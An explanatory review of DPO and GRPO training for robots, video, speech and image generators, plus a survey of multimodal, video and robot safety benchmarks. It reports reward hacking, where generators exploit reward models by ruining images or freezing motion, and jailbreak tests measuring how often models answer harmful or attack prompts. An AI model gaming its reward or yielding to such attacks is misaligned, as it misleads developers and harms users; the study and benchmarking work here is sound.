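Zhang and colleagues ranked the attempts automatically. One AI model divided a task into stages, and another wrote a formula to penalise faults in each stage, such as coming too close to an obstacle. The penalties combine so that one bad stage lowers the score of the whole attempt. The final score also included whether the robot succeeded and the probability the policy had assigned to the attempt. The probability term favours behaviour the robot already tends towards. For each task, the researchers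 paired every one of the best attempts with every one of the worst. They trained on the pairs, collected new attempts and repeated the process.

In 300 real-world experiments across 30 tasks, the trained robot succeeded 50.3% of the time on average, compared with 39.3% for a version trained with DPO on single steps and 32.3% for OpenVLA trained only to imitate successful demonstrations. DPO also learns from failed attempts, which imitation does not use. With cost functions that emphasised safety, the method reduced the collision rate by 37%.

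### Video: an unstable loss and a bias towards stillness

Diffusion-DPO's loss works for video generators with little change. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models*, consider DPO particularly attractive for video because good video reward models are hard to train. Some developers make preference pairs much as Majumder and colleagues did. In one method that Li and colleagues describe, the preferred video is real and the rejected one is the same video with visible faults edited in.

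However, training is often unstable. *Reg-DPO* (2025) traces this to a flaw in the loss, which constrains only the gap between winner and loser. In the earlier example, the model's error fell from 0.1000 to 0.0997 on the winner and rose to 0.1001 on the loser. Suppose the errors had instead risen to 0.1002 on the winner and 0.1006 on the loser. The bracket would still be −0.0004 and the loss would still be 0.37, but the model would be worse at producing both, including the one people liked.

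A large strength setting $B$ also causes trouble, because the first corrections are strong but soon fade. A pair's weight is 0.31 at a score gap of 0.8, but only about 0.0003 at a gap of 8, where the pair has almost no effect. *Reg-DPO* links this rapid decline to swings in the size of the corrections.

Neither problem is specific to video. Hung and colleagues saw errors rise on both winning and losing sounds, and corrected this by adding the model's ordinary training loss on the winner. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) found that long training with Diffusion-DPO made still images oversaturated or distorted. Both problems are probably worse in video because the squared error combines every number in every frame, which gives the model many more ways to widen the gap without improving the winner. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) adapted Diffusion-DPO to flow models and found that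 letting the drift penalty vary with the noise level, as the original formula does, led to reward hacking and visual faults. Changing that schedule made training steadier.

Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) noticed in *DenseDPO* that people labelling video preferences often choose the clip with less movement, because video generators make fewer visible mistakes in slow scenes. DPO on these labels then teaches the generator to produce nearly still videos. Wu and colleagues compare this to people's tendency to favour longer written answers.

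One way to protect motion when using DPO on a video generator is to build each preference pair from a real video. Researchers add enough noise to blur the video's details but not its overall motion, then have the generator clean up two copies with different noise. Both results show the same movement, so people judge the details. This protected the motion, but on its own it lowered visual quality and the match to the prompt, because such similar pairs offer less to learn from.

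Wu and colleagues got more out of each pair of videos by having labellers compare short segments, such as each second, instead of whole clips. In more than 60% of the pairs, the winner varied between segments, so a single label would have rewarded some faulty footage. With a third as many labelled pairs, the segment method produced much better motion than ordinary DPO and matched it on quality, consistency and fit to the prompt. It also made automatic labelling practical, because existing AI models judged short segments well but five-second clips poorly. Training on their labels worked almost as well as training on human labels.

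### Models that read images

DPO needs no new mathematics for a model that answers in text, but it can still change how the model handles pictures. Song, Yun and colleagues tested this in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2026), first released in October 2025. In the title, "RL" refers to DPO and "SFT" to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers.

DPO and fine-tuning used the same 20,000 examples, each with a picture, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. With one size of vision encoder, the part of the model that processes pictures, DPO scored 4.2 percentage points higher than fine-tuning on reading text and charts, and 2.4 points higher on other tasks that depend on visual detail. Its advantage was only about 0.3 points on questions that depend mainly on knowledge. In another test, DPO averaged 60.4 with 3,000 examples, while fine-tuning averaged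 59.5 with 40,000. The comparison slightly favours DPO, because fine-tuning ignores the rejected answers and so gets less information from each example.

Song and colleagues then removed the vision encoders and tested them alone on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test. Encoders trained with DPO were up to about 2 points more accurate. DPO had therefore improved the vision encoders even though the preferences were between sentences, not pictures.

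### What fixed pairs save and what they miss

DPO spread easily across modalities because generating samples is the compute-intensive part of reinforcement learning in most of them. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, note that an image generator needs dozens to hundreds of steps per picture, so sampling takes far more compute than it does for text. With DPO, developers generate samples only once, to make the preference pairs, or skip this step by using somebody else's pairs. In *Golden Anchor for Video Generation* (2026), for example, developers made four pictures per prompt, turned each into a video with a second model, and scored the videos, all before training began. They then used the results to train the picture generator.

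The drawback is that the model doesn't explore. If a robot knocks the cup over in every recorded attempt, the pairs can teach it which failure is less bad, but they contain no example of lifting the cup. The pairs may also come from a different model. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) argues that DPO assumes pairs resembling what the model currently generates, and that Diffusion-DPO breaks this assumption by training on outside collections such as Pick-a-Pic. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that a reward model has an advantage here, because developers can use it to score outputs for new prompts and reuse it in later rounds.

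This is why Zhang and Hung's teams both collected fresh samples between rounds, giving up some of DPO's efficiency. Much of the later work on robots has moved to PPO and GRPO, which learn by trial and error. *RLinf-VLA* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites their ability to explore beyond expert demonstrations as a reason to use such methods. In video, developers now often combine the approaches. *Diffusion-APO* (2026) describes a pipeline that explores online before applying DPO to fixed pairs, and *TeleBoost* (2026) applies DPO after GRPO to remove specific faults such as frozen frames and warped shapes.

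## GRPO: from mathematics problems to hearing, image generation and robot arms

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) introduced GRPO to train a language model on mathematics problems. Like DPO, GRPO uses less computing power than PPO, but it does so by removing one of the networks PPO needs instead of giving up exploration.

PPO trains a value model alongside the policy to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn, and reinforces answers that do better than predicted. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train on text, because the reward normally arrives at the last token and the value model has to make a prediction at every token before that. GRPO replaces this prediction with the average score of several answers the policy gives to the same question.

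### A group of four answers

For a group of $G$ answers with scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $s$ is the standard deviation of its scores.

Suppose a model answers one problem four times and only the first answer is right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
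|---|---|---|---|
| First (right) | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| Second (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Third (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Fourth (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so training makes all the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the other three less likely. If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. An answer with the rarer result always has a stronger effect on training. If all four had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem, so developers need problems that the model solves some of the time.

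Training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\Big\}$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model.

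The "clip" part limits each update, as in PPO. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a right answer had a probability of 0.50. Raising it to 0.60 increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. If the token was in a wrong answer, lowering its probability increases the objective only until it reaches 0.40. If its probability rises instead, the clip does not limit the penalty.

This limit had no effect in Shao and colleagues' experiment. They updated the policy only once per batch of new answers, so the old and new policies were identical when the ratios were computed, and every ratio was 1. The limit matters when developers use the same batch for several updates, which is more tempting when samples take a lot of time or compute to generate.

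Training started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate good solutions. The model generated 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions, and a reward model scored them. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Accuracy on a Chinese test also rose, from 84.6% to 88.8%, although the reinforcement learning used only English questions.

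*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made GRPO famous eleven months later. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes how DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero without human-written reasoning to imitate. Fixed rules scored its answers by comparing them with known solutions, running any code and checking the format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of conversational examples and alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. Only the last stage used reward models for human preferences, and it also aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness. GRPO works with both fixed rules and reward models because it needs only a number for each output.

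### Models that hear or see but answer in text

A model that takes in a recording and replies in text still produces tokens with known probabilities, so the formulas above apply unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Outperforms Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) applied GRPO to Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about sounds. In one question, the model has to choose whether a clickety-clack noise comes from a train, footsteps, a factory machine or a galloping horse. The model gave eight answers to each question, and each answer earned one point for being right and another for following the required format.

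The training set had about 38,000 questions originally written about videos. The researchers kept only the videos' sound and changed the word "video" to "audio" in the questions. They tested the model on MMAU test-mini, which has 1,000 questions about speech, music and everyday sounds, taken from a different source.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 49.2% |
| Trained to imitate right answers, all parameters | 51.8% |
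| Trained to imitate right answers, small add-on only | 56.4% |
| GRPO, with written reasoning | 61.1% |
| GRPO, answer only | 64.5% |
| People | 82.2% |

Written reasoning, which had made DeepSeek-R1 famous, brought no clear benefit. The 3.4-point gap on 1,000 questions could be partly chance, so it is weak evidence that reasoning does harm. In an earlier study, just prompting the original model to reason had raised its score to 57.8%. GRPO may have provided most of that benefit without the written steps. Li and colleagues think GRPO suits this task because the answer is hard to find in the sound but trivial to check.

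Image generators that produce tokens are nearly as easy to train this way, since they also supply exact probabilities. Liang and colleagues list three trained with GRPO: SimpleAR, T2I-R1 and ReasonGen-R1. In T2I-R1, one round of GRPO reinforces both the model's reasoning about what the picture should contain and its choice of image tokens.

### Speech: a network that predicts a bell curve

GRPO is harder to apply to flow models, because the usual sampler follows a fixed path from noise to output. *F5R-TTS* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, April 2025) avoided this problem for speech, in a voice-cloning model that reads out any text in the voice of a speaker it has heard in a short recording. The paper changed the last layer of the network to predict the centre and width of a bell curve instead of a single value, so that the output is a random draw with a known probability.

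The drawback is that they had to pre-train the altered network, which took a million updates on 7,226 hours of Mandarin speech. GRPO took only 1,100 more. To compute the reward, a speech recogniser transcribed each clip to count wrong words, and another network measured how closely the voice matched the speaker's. ByteDance's Seed-TTS had already used the same two measures, with older reinforcement-learning methods, on a speech model that generates tokens.

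On ordinary sentences, the share of wrong words fell from 2.10% for the unaltered model to 2.01% after the network was altered and 1.48% after GRPO, so most of the gain came from the reinforcement learning. The similarity score rose from 0.698 for the unaltered model to 0.730 after GRPO. On tongue twisters and repetitive text, the error rate fell proportionally less, from 11.30% to 10.63%. Sun and colleagues tested with a different recogniser and a different voice-matching network from those used in training, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned the quirks of the networks that scored it in training. The similarity reward also makes the model better at copying voices, the ability that impersonation depends on.

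### Images: the same pictures by a random path

A month later, Liu and colleagues published *Flow-GRPO*, which requires a change to the sampler but not to the network. They presented it as the first online reinforcement learning method for flow models but cited the speech work as concurrent, so "first for images" is more accurate.

In a flow model, time $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (the finished picture). A partly noisy picture is a blend, $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$, of the picture $x_0$ and the noise $x_1$. The network predicts the velocity $v$, which is the difference $x_1-x_0$, and the usual sampler follows it backwards:

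$$dx=v\,dt$$

Nothing in this equation is random. Adding random noise at each step would not be enough, because the picture would then contain more noise than the network expects at that stage. Liu and colleagues therefore added a correction as well:

$$dx=\left[v+\frac{\sigma^2}{2t}\big(x+(1-t)v\big)\right]dt+\sigma\,dw$$

The term $\sigma\,dw$ is the fresh noise, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The expression $x+(1-t)v$ is the network's estimate of the noise $x_1$. So at every step, the sampler removes a little more of the estimated noise than usual and replaces it with new noise.

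The researchers wrote down how the distribution of partly noisy pictures changes over time under each equation, set the two equal, and solved for the correction. Individual paths become random, but the distribution at each noise level stays the same.

Suppose that at $t=0.5$ one number in the picture is 0.80, and the network predicts a velocity of 0.60. The estimated noise is 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 1.10. In a step of length 0.1, the usual sampler subtracts 0.06 and always arrives at 0.74. With $\sigma$ at 0.7, the random sampler subtracts about another 0.05, which gives 0.69, and then adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.22. The next value is therefore drawn from a bell curve, which makes it possible to compute the probability ratio that GRPO uses. The drift penalty is also easy to compute, because it is proportional to the squared difference between the velocities predicted by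 the trained and original models.

The distributions match exactly only if the steps are infinitely small and the network is perfect. With 40 steps, pictures from the two samplers looked the same. The 10-step pictures used for training were visibly worse, but GRPO needs only their relative quality within each group. Too little noise slowed learning because the 24 pictures in each group were too alike, and far too much noise spoiled the pictures so badly that none earned any reward.

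Training raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval from 63% to 95%, compared with 84% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GenEval tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right colours and places. Accuracy in drawing requested words rose from 59% to 92%. The GenEval result somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because GenEval's own scripts generated the training prompts and the same kind of automatic check supplied both the reward and the final score.

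Tests on unfamiliar material are more informative. After training on 60 kinds of object, the model scored 90% on 20 other kinds, up from 64%. After training with two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On a separate benchmark with quite different prompts, its score for arranging objects rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while its score for textures fell from 0.734 to 0.724.

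Liu and colleagues also compared GRPO with an online version of DPO that had the same number of new images to learn from. GRPO did much better on GenEval and on a model of human preferences, probably in part because DPO used only the best and worst image in each group, while GRPO learned from all 24.

### Video

In the same month, *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of random sampler to flow models, older diffusion models and video. The researchers trained on more than 10,000 prompts, whereas they considered DDPO unstable on sets of more than about 100. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, their method raised the score on HPS-v2.1, a model that predicts which images people prefer, from 0.239 to 0.365. DDPO reached 0.297 and online DPO 0.241. ReFL reached 0.357, but it needs a lot of memory for video.

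Training on video took 64 GPUs, compared with 8 for Stable Diffusion. On HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, the score for visual quality rose by 56% and the score for motion by 181%. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model that gave the scores was also the reward in training, and because percentages depend on where a scale has its zero, which is arbitrary for many reward models. The researchers also left out the score for matching the prompt because it was too unstable. Human artists compared videos for 200 prompts and preferred those from the trained model, which is better evidence of improvement.

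By October 2025, the Chinese company Meituan had used GRPO in training a complete, openly released video generator. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes the model, which has 13.6 billion parameters, and reports GRPO training with groups of only four videos and 500 updates. In Meituan's own comparison, people rated the model about level with the commercial PixVerse-V5, preferring one 242 times and the other 246, and behind Google's Veo 3. The comparison covers the whole model, so it doesn't show how much GRPO contributed.

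The developers changed GRPO's formula to suit small groups and unreliable scores. Suppose four videos score 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50. The differences may just be reward model errors, but dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation gives the second and third videos advantages of +1.41 and −1.41. The developers instead divided by the largest standard deviation of any group in the batch. If that is 0.2, the advantages shrink to +0.05 and −0.05.

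### Reward hacking, with and without a penalty

*Flow-GRPO* has some of the clearest measurements of reward hacking in image generation. Liu and colleagues trained the same model with and without the drift penalty, then used other prompts and scores to check how its images had changed overall.

| Trained on | Drift penalty | Score on that task | Picture quality | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
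| Nothing (original model) | – | 0.63 (objects), 0.59 (lettering) | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Lettering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Lettering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |

The scores on the trained tasks don't show the damage. Both versions trained on objects reached 0.95, but image quality collapsed in the one without the penalty. The penalty prevented most of this, though it still failed on some prompts. It barely lowered the final score, but training took longer. It also helped more than early stopping would have, contrary to the evidence from language models that Black and colleagues had cited.

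Xue and colleagues saw little difference when they removed the penalty, and left it out by default. Different rewards may explain the disagreement. An object detector scores only the objects, so a model can ruin the rest of the picture without lowering its reward, whereas HPS-v2.1 rates the whole picture. This would also explain why Liu and colleagues' model lost only variety when trained on human preferences without the penalty.

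A broad reward is not safe either, as the results for FLUX, a larger flow model, show:

| Model | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP (match to the prompt) | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| Trained on HPS-v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| Trained on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Training only on HPS-v2.1, a score for human preference, made the pictures look oily and less faithful to the prompt. Adding CLIP as a second reward corrected this and raised the score on GenEval, which was not part of the training, above its original level, but it reduced the gain in HPS-v2.1 by more than two fifths. Xue and colleagues computed a separate advantage for each reward and added the advantages together, so that a reward with a wide range of scores would not dominate. Developers must still judge how to balance the rewards, and a goal with a weak signal, such as safety,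 can still have too little influence on training.

Video generators can also exploit a reward model by reducing movement. When LongCat-Video's developers used only HPSv3, a reward model for still images, the generator drifted towards videos with hardly any movement, as can also happen with DPO. The developers added a reward for motion to counteract this. The motion reward model favoured certain colours, so they gave it only black-and-white video, both in training and when scoring.

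Xue and colleagues also found that training became unstable and led to reward hacking when the videos in a group started from different noise. They therefore gave all videos for the same prompt the same starting noise.

### One score for many steps

GRPO gives every step of an output the same advantage. This is crude for images, because the early noise-removal steps settle the layout and the late ones fill in details. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, by Liu, He and Li, reviews several ways to work out how much each step contributed to the result.

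One method, DenseGRPO, predicts the finished picture at each step and rewards the step according to how much the prediction has improved. This raised the PickScore from 22.5 to 23.1. TreeGRPO lets several paths branch off from the same partly finished picture. Because the branches share everything up to that point, any difference in their final scores must come from later steps. Training ran 2.4 times as fast with no loss of quality. LongCat-Video's developers and another team independently arrived at a third approach, which adds randomness at only one step.

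### Robot arms

For a robot, the group is several attempts at the same task, each usually scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each attempt takes a lot of time and computation, even in a simulator. After every short burst of movement, the simulator must calculate what has moved and draw new camera images, and the policy must run again. If the policy produces its movements by removing noise, each burst takes several passes through the network.

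*Z-1* (June 2026) describes several ways to learn more from these attempts. Its developers started from π0.5, a model from the π series, and used Chen and colleagues' random sampler for robots. In many tasks the arm first approaches an object and then handles it. With ordinary GRPO, every attempt repeats the approach, and the final score may depend more on a lucky approach than on a good grasp. The developers therefore ran the approach once, copied the simulator's state and started all the other attempts from there. If the approach itself needed practice, they let the attempts branch off in stages, much as TreeGRPO does for images. This method doesn't work on a real robot, because nobody can exactly copy a physical scene halfway through a task.

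Z-1's developers also gave quicker successes higher scores. If the score shrinks by 1% with each burst of movement, a success after 20 bursts earns 0.82 and one after 50 earns 0.61. When every attempt in a group succeeds, the ordinary formula would give the slower ones negative advantages and so discourage behaviour that worked. The developers instead subtracted the lowest score in the group, which leaves the slowest success at zero and the others above it.

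On 24 simulated household tasks, such as opening drawers and making coffee, the average success rate was 80.6% after GRPO, compared with 67.4% after imitation alone. The developers ran GRPO on each task separately and chose different settings for different tasks, so the 80.6% is an average over specialised models and doesn't show that one model could do all 24 tasks.

Giving every step the same advantage also causes problems in training robots. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?*, describe a robot that drops a hammer early on, tries to pick it up and runs out of time. The whole attempt scores 0, so GRPO discourages the efforts to recover as strongly as the original mistake.

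Their solution, Martingale GRPO, leaves out corrections to anything the robot does after an attempt can no longer succeed. Those later actions can't affect the score, so their corrections cancel out on average over many attempts and only add noise in any single batch. The researchers proved that leaving them out doesn't change the expected update and can't make it noisier.

To identify when an attempt has become hopeless, Zhao and colleagues used 1,024 annotated recordings of failures to train a model that interprets video. The model finds the last visible mistake from which the robot did not recover, and training applies the penalty only up to that point. The model processes the whole recording first, so its choice depends on later events, a case the proof doesn't strictly cover. The method still achieved a higher average success rate than ordinary GRPO on seven simulated tasks. In tests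 on two of those tasks, it also did better than cutting off the penalty at random points or weakening it throughout.

### Dates and volume

The audio study came 13 months after GRPO was first published but only two months after DeepSeek-R1. Speech generation followed in April 2025, and images and video in May. Technical difficulty can't explain the wait of more than a year, because training a model to answer questions about sound required no new mathematics. More likely, few people working on other modalities took an interest in GRPO until DeepSeek-R1 showed what it could do. Li, Sun and Xue's teams all refer to DeepSeek's work as an example or inspiration. After DeepSeek-R1, extending GRPO to flow models took only one or two months longer than extending it to questions about sound, even though the mathematics was harder.

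By March 2026, ten months after *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, He and Li had counted more than 200 papers in the line of research it started. These covered image and video generation, image editing, the repair of damaged pictures, 3D objects, speech and robots. The count measures activity better than progress, because many of the methods are variations tested on the same few scores, such as PickScore and GenEval.

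Improvements now also pass directly between the newer modalities. *FlowTTS-GRPO*, a June 2026 paper on training a speech generator with several rewards at once, cites earlier work on speech as well as *Flow-GRPO* and a faster variant, MixGRPO, both developed for images.

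## Safety evaluations for images, sound, video and robots

At the end of 2023, nearly all published safety tests for generative AI assessed only text. In a survey for Google DeepMind, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) published a list of the existing tests. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) extended the survey to 15 December 2023 in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* and found more than 200 evaluations. Few assessed images, four assessed generated sound, and none assessed generated video.

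The review included papers and online reports from 2018 or later that contained an evaluation and reported results from a generative AI system. An evaluation could be a set of inputs with a way of scoring the outputs, or a method such as red-teaming. The team searched academic databases and the websites of policy organisations, read developers' documentation, followed citations and invited submissions through an online form.

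The zero for video is partly a result of these rules. Researchers had already built tests for harmful video, and Rauh and colleagues cite three of them, but nobody had applied those tests to a generative model. The search covered only English-language publications. Its search terms included the names of major commercial models, among them speech and music generators such as Voicebox and MusicLM, but no dedicated video generator. The count could not include tests that developers ran privately. Robots are missing because Weidinger and colleagues defined generative AI as models that take in and produce text, images, sound and video.

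Still, convincing speech and music generators already existed, and some of their likely faults were well known. For example, researchers had shown that speech recognisers work less well for some dialects, but Rauh and colleagues found no tool for checking whether speech generators have the same bias.

### Two shortcuts from text

Rauh and colleagues suggest two quick ways to extend text tests to other modalities. Testers can reuse existing prompts, datasets and scoring tools. They can also use a speech recogniser or image captioner to turn a model's output into text, then apply a text test to it.

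Reusing tests saves work, but a narrow test can become the standard measure of a broad problem. Winogender and WinoBias originally tested whether a language model could work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers now use them to measure social bias in general, and OpenAI drew on the same idea to examine images from DALL·E 2. Of the 95 evaluations of stereotypes and toxic content in the survey, 23% measured bias through links between gender and occupation. An image generator could draw equal numbers of male and female doctors and still caricature people by religion, age or disability.

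Transcription keeps only the words, so a sarcastic sentence can look sincere. A recording in a real person's cloned voice produces the same transcript as a recording of anyone else saying the same words, so a text test can't detect the impersonation. Converting sound or images to text also adds errors. If a captioner tends to call motorcyclists men, a bias test based on its captions will measure the captioner's bias along with the generator's.

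Some harms arise only from a combination of modalities. Rauh and colleagues give the example of the caption "these smell bad", which is harmless under a picture of a skunk but insulting under a picture of a group of people. Testing the caption and the picture separately would miss the insult. Similarly, footage of a routine military exercise becomes disinformation when someone adds fictional commentary about an invasion.

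### Harmful requests in pictures, sound and video

Safety tests for image inputs came earlier than those for sound, video and robots. MM-SafetyBench, released in November 2023, has 5,040 prompts, many of which pair a question with a picture meant to draw out an unsafe answer. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that five leading models answered safely between 79% and 95% of the time on this test. By then, developers had had about two years to train against attacks of this kind. On VLJailbreakBench, a newer and harder set of attacks with images, the same models answered safely between 42% and 99% of the time.

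*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026; first released in August 2025) tests models that accept text, images, video and sound together. It takes 972 harmful requests from five older benchmarks, including MM-SafetyBench, and presents each in 24 versions. A request might appear as typed text, lettering in a picture, a generated image or video, synthetic speech, or several of these at once. Because the request stays the same, differences in a model's responses show how much its safety depends on the form of the input.

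A model that fails to understand a spoken request may look safe because its answer is useless. To avoid treating such failures as safe, Pan and colleagues also asked each model to describe what it saw or heard, and counted only the cases it had understood. The table shows the share of those cases in which the model gave a harmful answer.

| Model | One kind of input | Text plus one other kind | Text, sound and a picture or video |
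|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 9% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7% | 20% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11% | 21% | 24% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5% | 37% | 37% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 18% | 47% | 60% |

VITA-1.5 was among the safest of the 11 models on single inputs, but it gave harmful answers to more than a third of mixed inputs. A test limited to one kind of input would have missed this. Newer models aren't always safer on mixed inputs, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse on them than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

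Pan and colleagues also combine the rates of harmful answers and refusals into one safety score. If $h$ is the harmful share and $f$ the refused share, the score is $(1-h)(1+0.5f)/1.5$. For Gemini 3 Pro on inputs that mix text, sound and pictures, they report a harmful share of 27.5% and a refused share of 63.5%. The formula then gives 0.64, but the published score is 0.75, so the rates are a better guide than the scores.

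Five language models voted on whether each answer was harmful, and people settled the close votes. In a sample of 500 answers, the models' majority agreed with the human majority 90% of the time. The larger limitation is that the inputs are written phrases read aloud by a synthetic voice, so they cover spoken words but not anger, pleading or a child's voice. The benchmark also tests only written answers, so it doesn't help fill the gap in tests of generated sound.

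### Generated video

*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), one of the first safety benchmarks for video generators, came out in July 2024, seven months after the survey's cut-off. Of its 4,400 prompts, real users wrote 2,325, GPT-4 wrote 1,230, and the other 845 came from methods for getting around safeguards. The prompts cover 12 kinds of risk, from gore to copyright. One of these, temporal risk, is specific to video. It arises when harmless frames form a harmful sequence, as when a billboard shows the first half of a swear word and then the second half.

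GPT-4 rated the videos from one frame per second, and at least three volunteers watched each video in full. The volunteers judged between 41% (Gen2) and 59% (Pika) of each generator's videos unsafe; both of these generators are commercial. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the volunteers' at above 0.8 on eight of the 12 risks. They matched least well on disturbing content, where the volunteers judged 98% of Pika's videos unsafe and GPT-4 rated only 73% unsafe. Miao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 has trouble recognizing what frightens people when a scene contains no gore.

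A low rate of unsafe videos in this benchmark doesn't always mean that a generator is safe. On temporal risk, people judged 91% of Pika's videos unsafe but only 3% to 4% of those from the other three generators. Those three had low rates because they couldn't produce the changes over time that make such a sequence harmful, not because they had special protection. A generator can therefore become less safe as it becomes more capable, even if its developer doesn't change the safeguards.

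Frame sampling has a similar weakness. It worked in 2024 because generated videos changed slowly, but it could miss a harmful image that appears for half a second between two samples. It also leaves out the sound.

### Video with sound

By 2026, generators could turn a mixture of text, pictures, sound and video into a video with a soundtrack. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), published in August, is a safety benchmark for these generators. Its 11,024 harmful requests cover all 11 ways of combining two or more of the four kinds of input. The researchers took some of the underlying ideas from older benchmarks, including T2VSafetyBench, and converted them into pictures, speech and video. In 1,450 of the requests, each part is harmless alone and only the combination is harmful.

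| Generator | Input combinations tested | Requests that led to a harmful video |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 11 | 91.7% |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 4 | 78.8% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 10 | 73.2% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 11 | 34.0% |

Seedance 2.0 is a commercial service with its own safeguards, while the other three are open models. Its lower average rate may therefore come from filters around the model rather than the model itself. The rate also varied widely by type of request. Seedance 2.0 produced harmful videos for 6% of requests that combined a picture, sound and video, but for 66% of those that combined text, sound and video.

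Jiang and colleagues first tried using three AI models to judge the results. All three agreed on only 62% of the videos, and they sometimes missed harm that depended on picture and sound together. Three human experts agreed on 96%, so the researchers used the experts' verdicts for all 32,592 videos. This makes the results more trustworthy but the test expensive to repeat. Developers who want to check every new version of a generator will probably have to rely on AI judges that are not yet good enough.

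### Robots

In March 2025, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark for models that might direct robots. The paper also introduced a method for having AI models write safety rules for robots from examples of undesirable situations. A typical ASIMOV comparison uses one picture with two instructions, one safe and one unsafe. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) ran the benchmark on 14 open models small enough for a robot's owner to host. The best model labelled 78% of cases correctly, and the weakest did no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

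*SafeMind* (2025) followed in September 2025 with SafeMindBench, which has 5,558 tests of four kinds:

- The instruction is dangerous, such as pouring hot water near a dog.
- The instruction is harmless but the scene makes it dangerous, such as turning on a microwave with a cat inside.
- The robot has to put several steps in a safe order, such as filling a pot before heating it.
- The instruction includes an explicit safety rule, such as adding oil no more than two steps after turning on the stove.

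The seven models tested acted safely in 26% to 39% of cases on average. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest average. It obeyed 91% of the explicit safety rules, but acted safely on only 9% of the dangerous instructions and in 24% of the dangerous scenes. No model exceeded 12% on dangerous instructions. The models could follow a stated safety rule, but they rarely worked out for themselves that they needed one. Adding safety checks at each stage of planning raised the average of a system based on GPT-4o to 72%, compared with 47% for the best existing design the researchers tried.

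SafeMindBench tests a model's decisions but not the movements that carry them out. An image generator drew the scenes, the models replied with written lists of actions, and GPT-4 compared each list with the expected behaviour. A written plan leaves out force, speed and aim, much as a transcript leaves out how something was said. A robot with a sensible plan can therefore still hit someone with its arm. Simulators can show some of these physical details, but according to *SafeMind*, objects sometimes float in mid-air in the simulators behind two earlier benchmarks.

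### Seven models across three settings

Developers and buyers often want to compare the same models in several modalities. In January 2026, Ma and colleagues tested five models on text alone and on text with images, and two others on image generation. They used standard harmful prompts and attacks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The table gives the safety scores of the five models that answer in text.

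| Model | Text: standard | Text: attacks | Text and images: standard | Text and images: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 54% | 92% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 41% | 83% | 75% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82% | 31% | 72% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80% | 33% | 83% | 79% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 46% | 68% | 68% |

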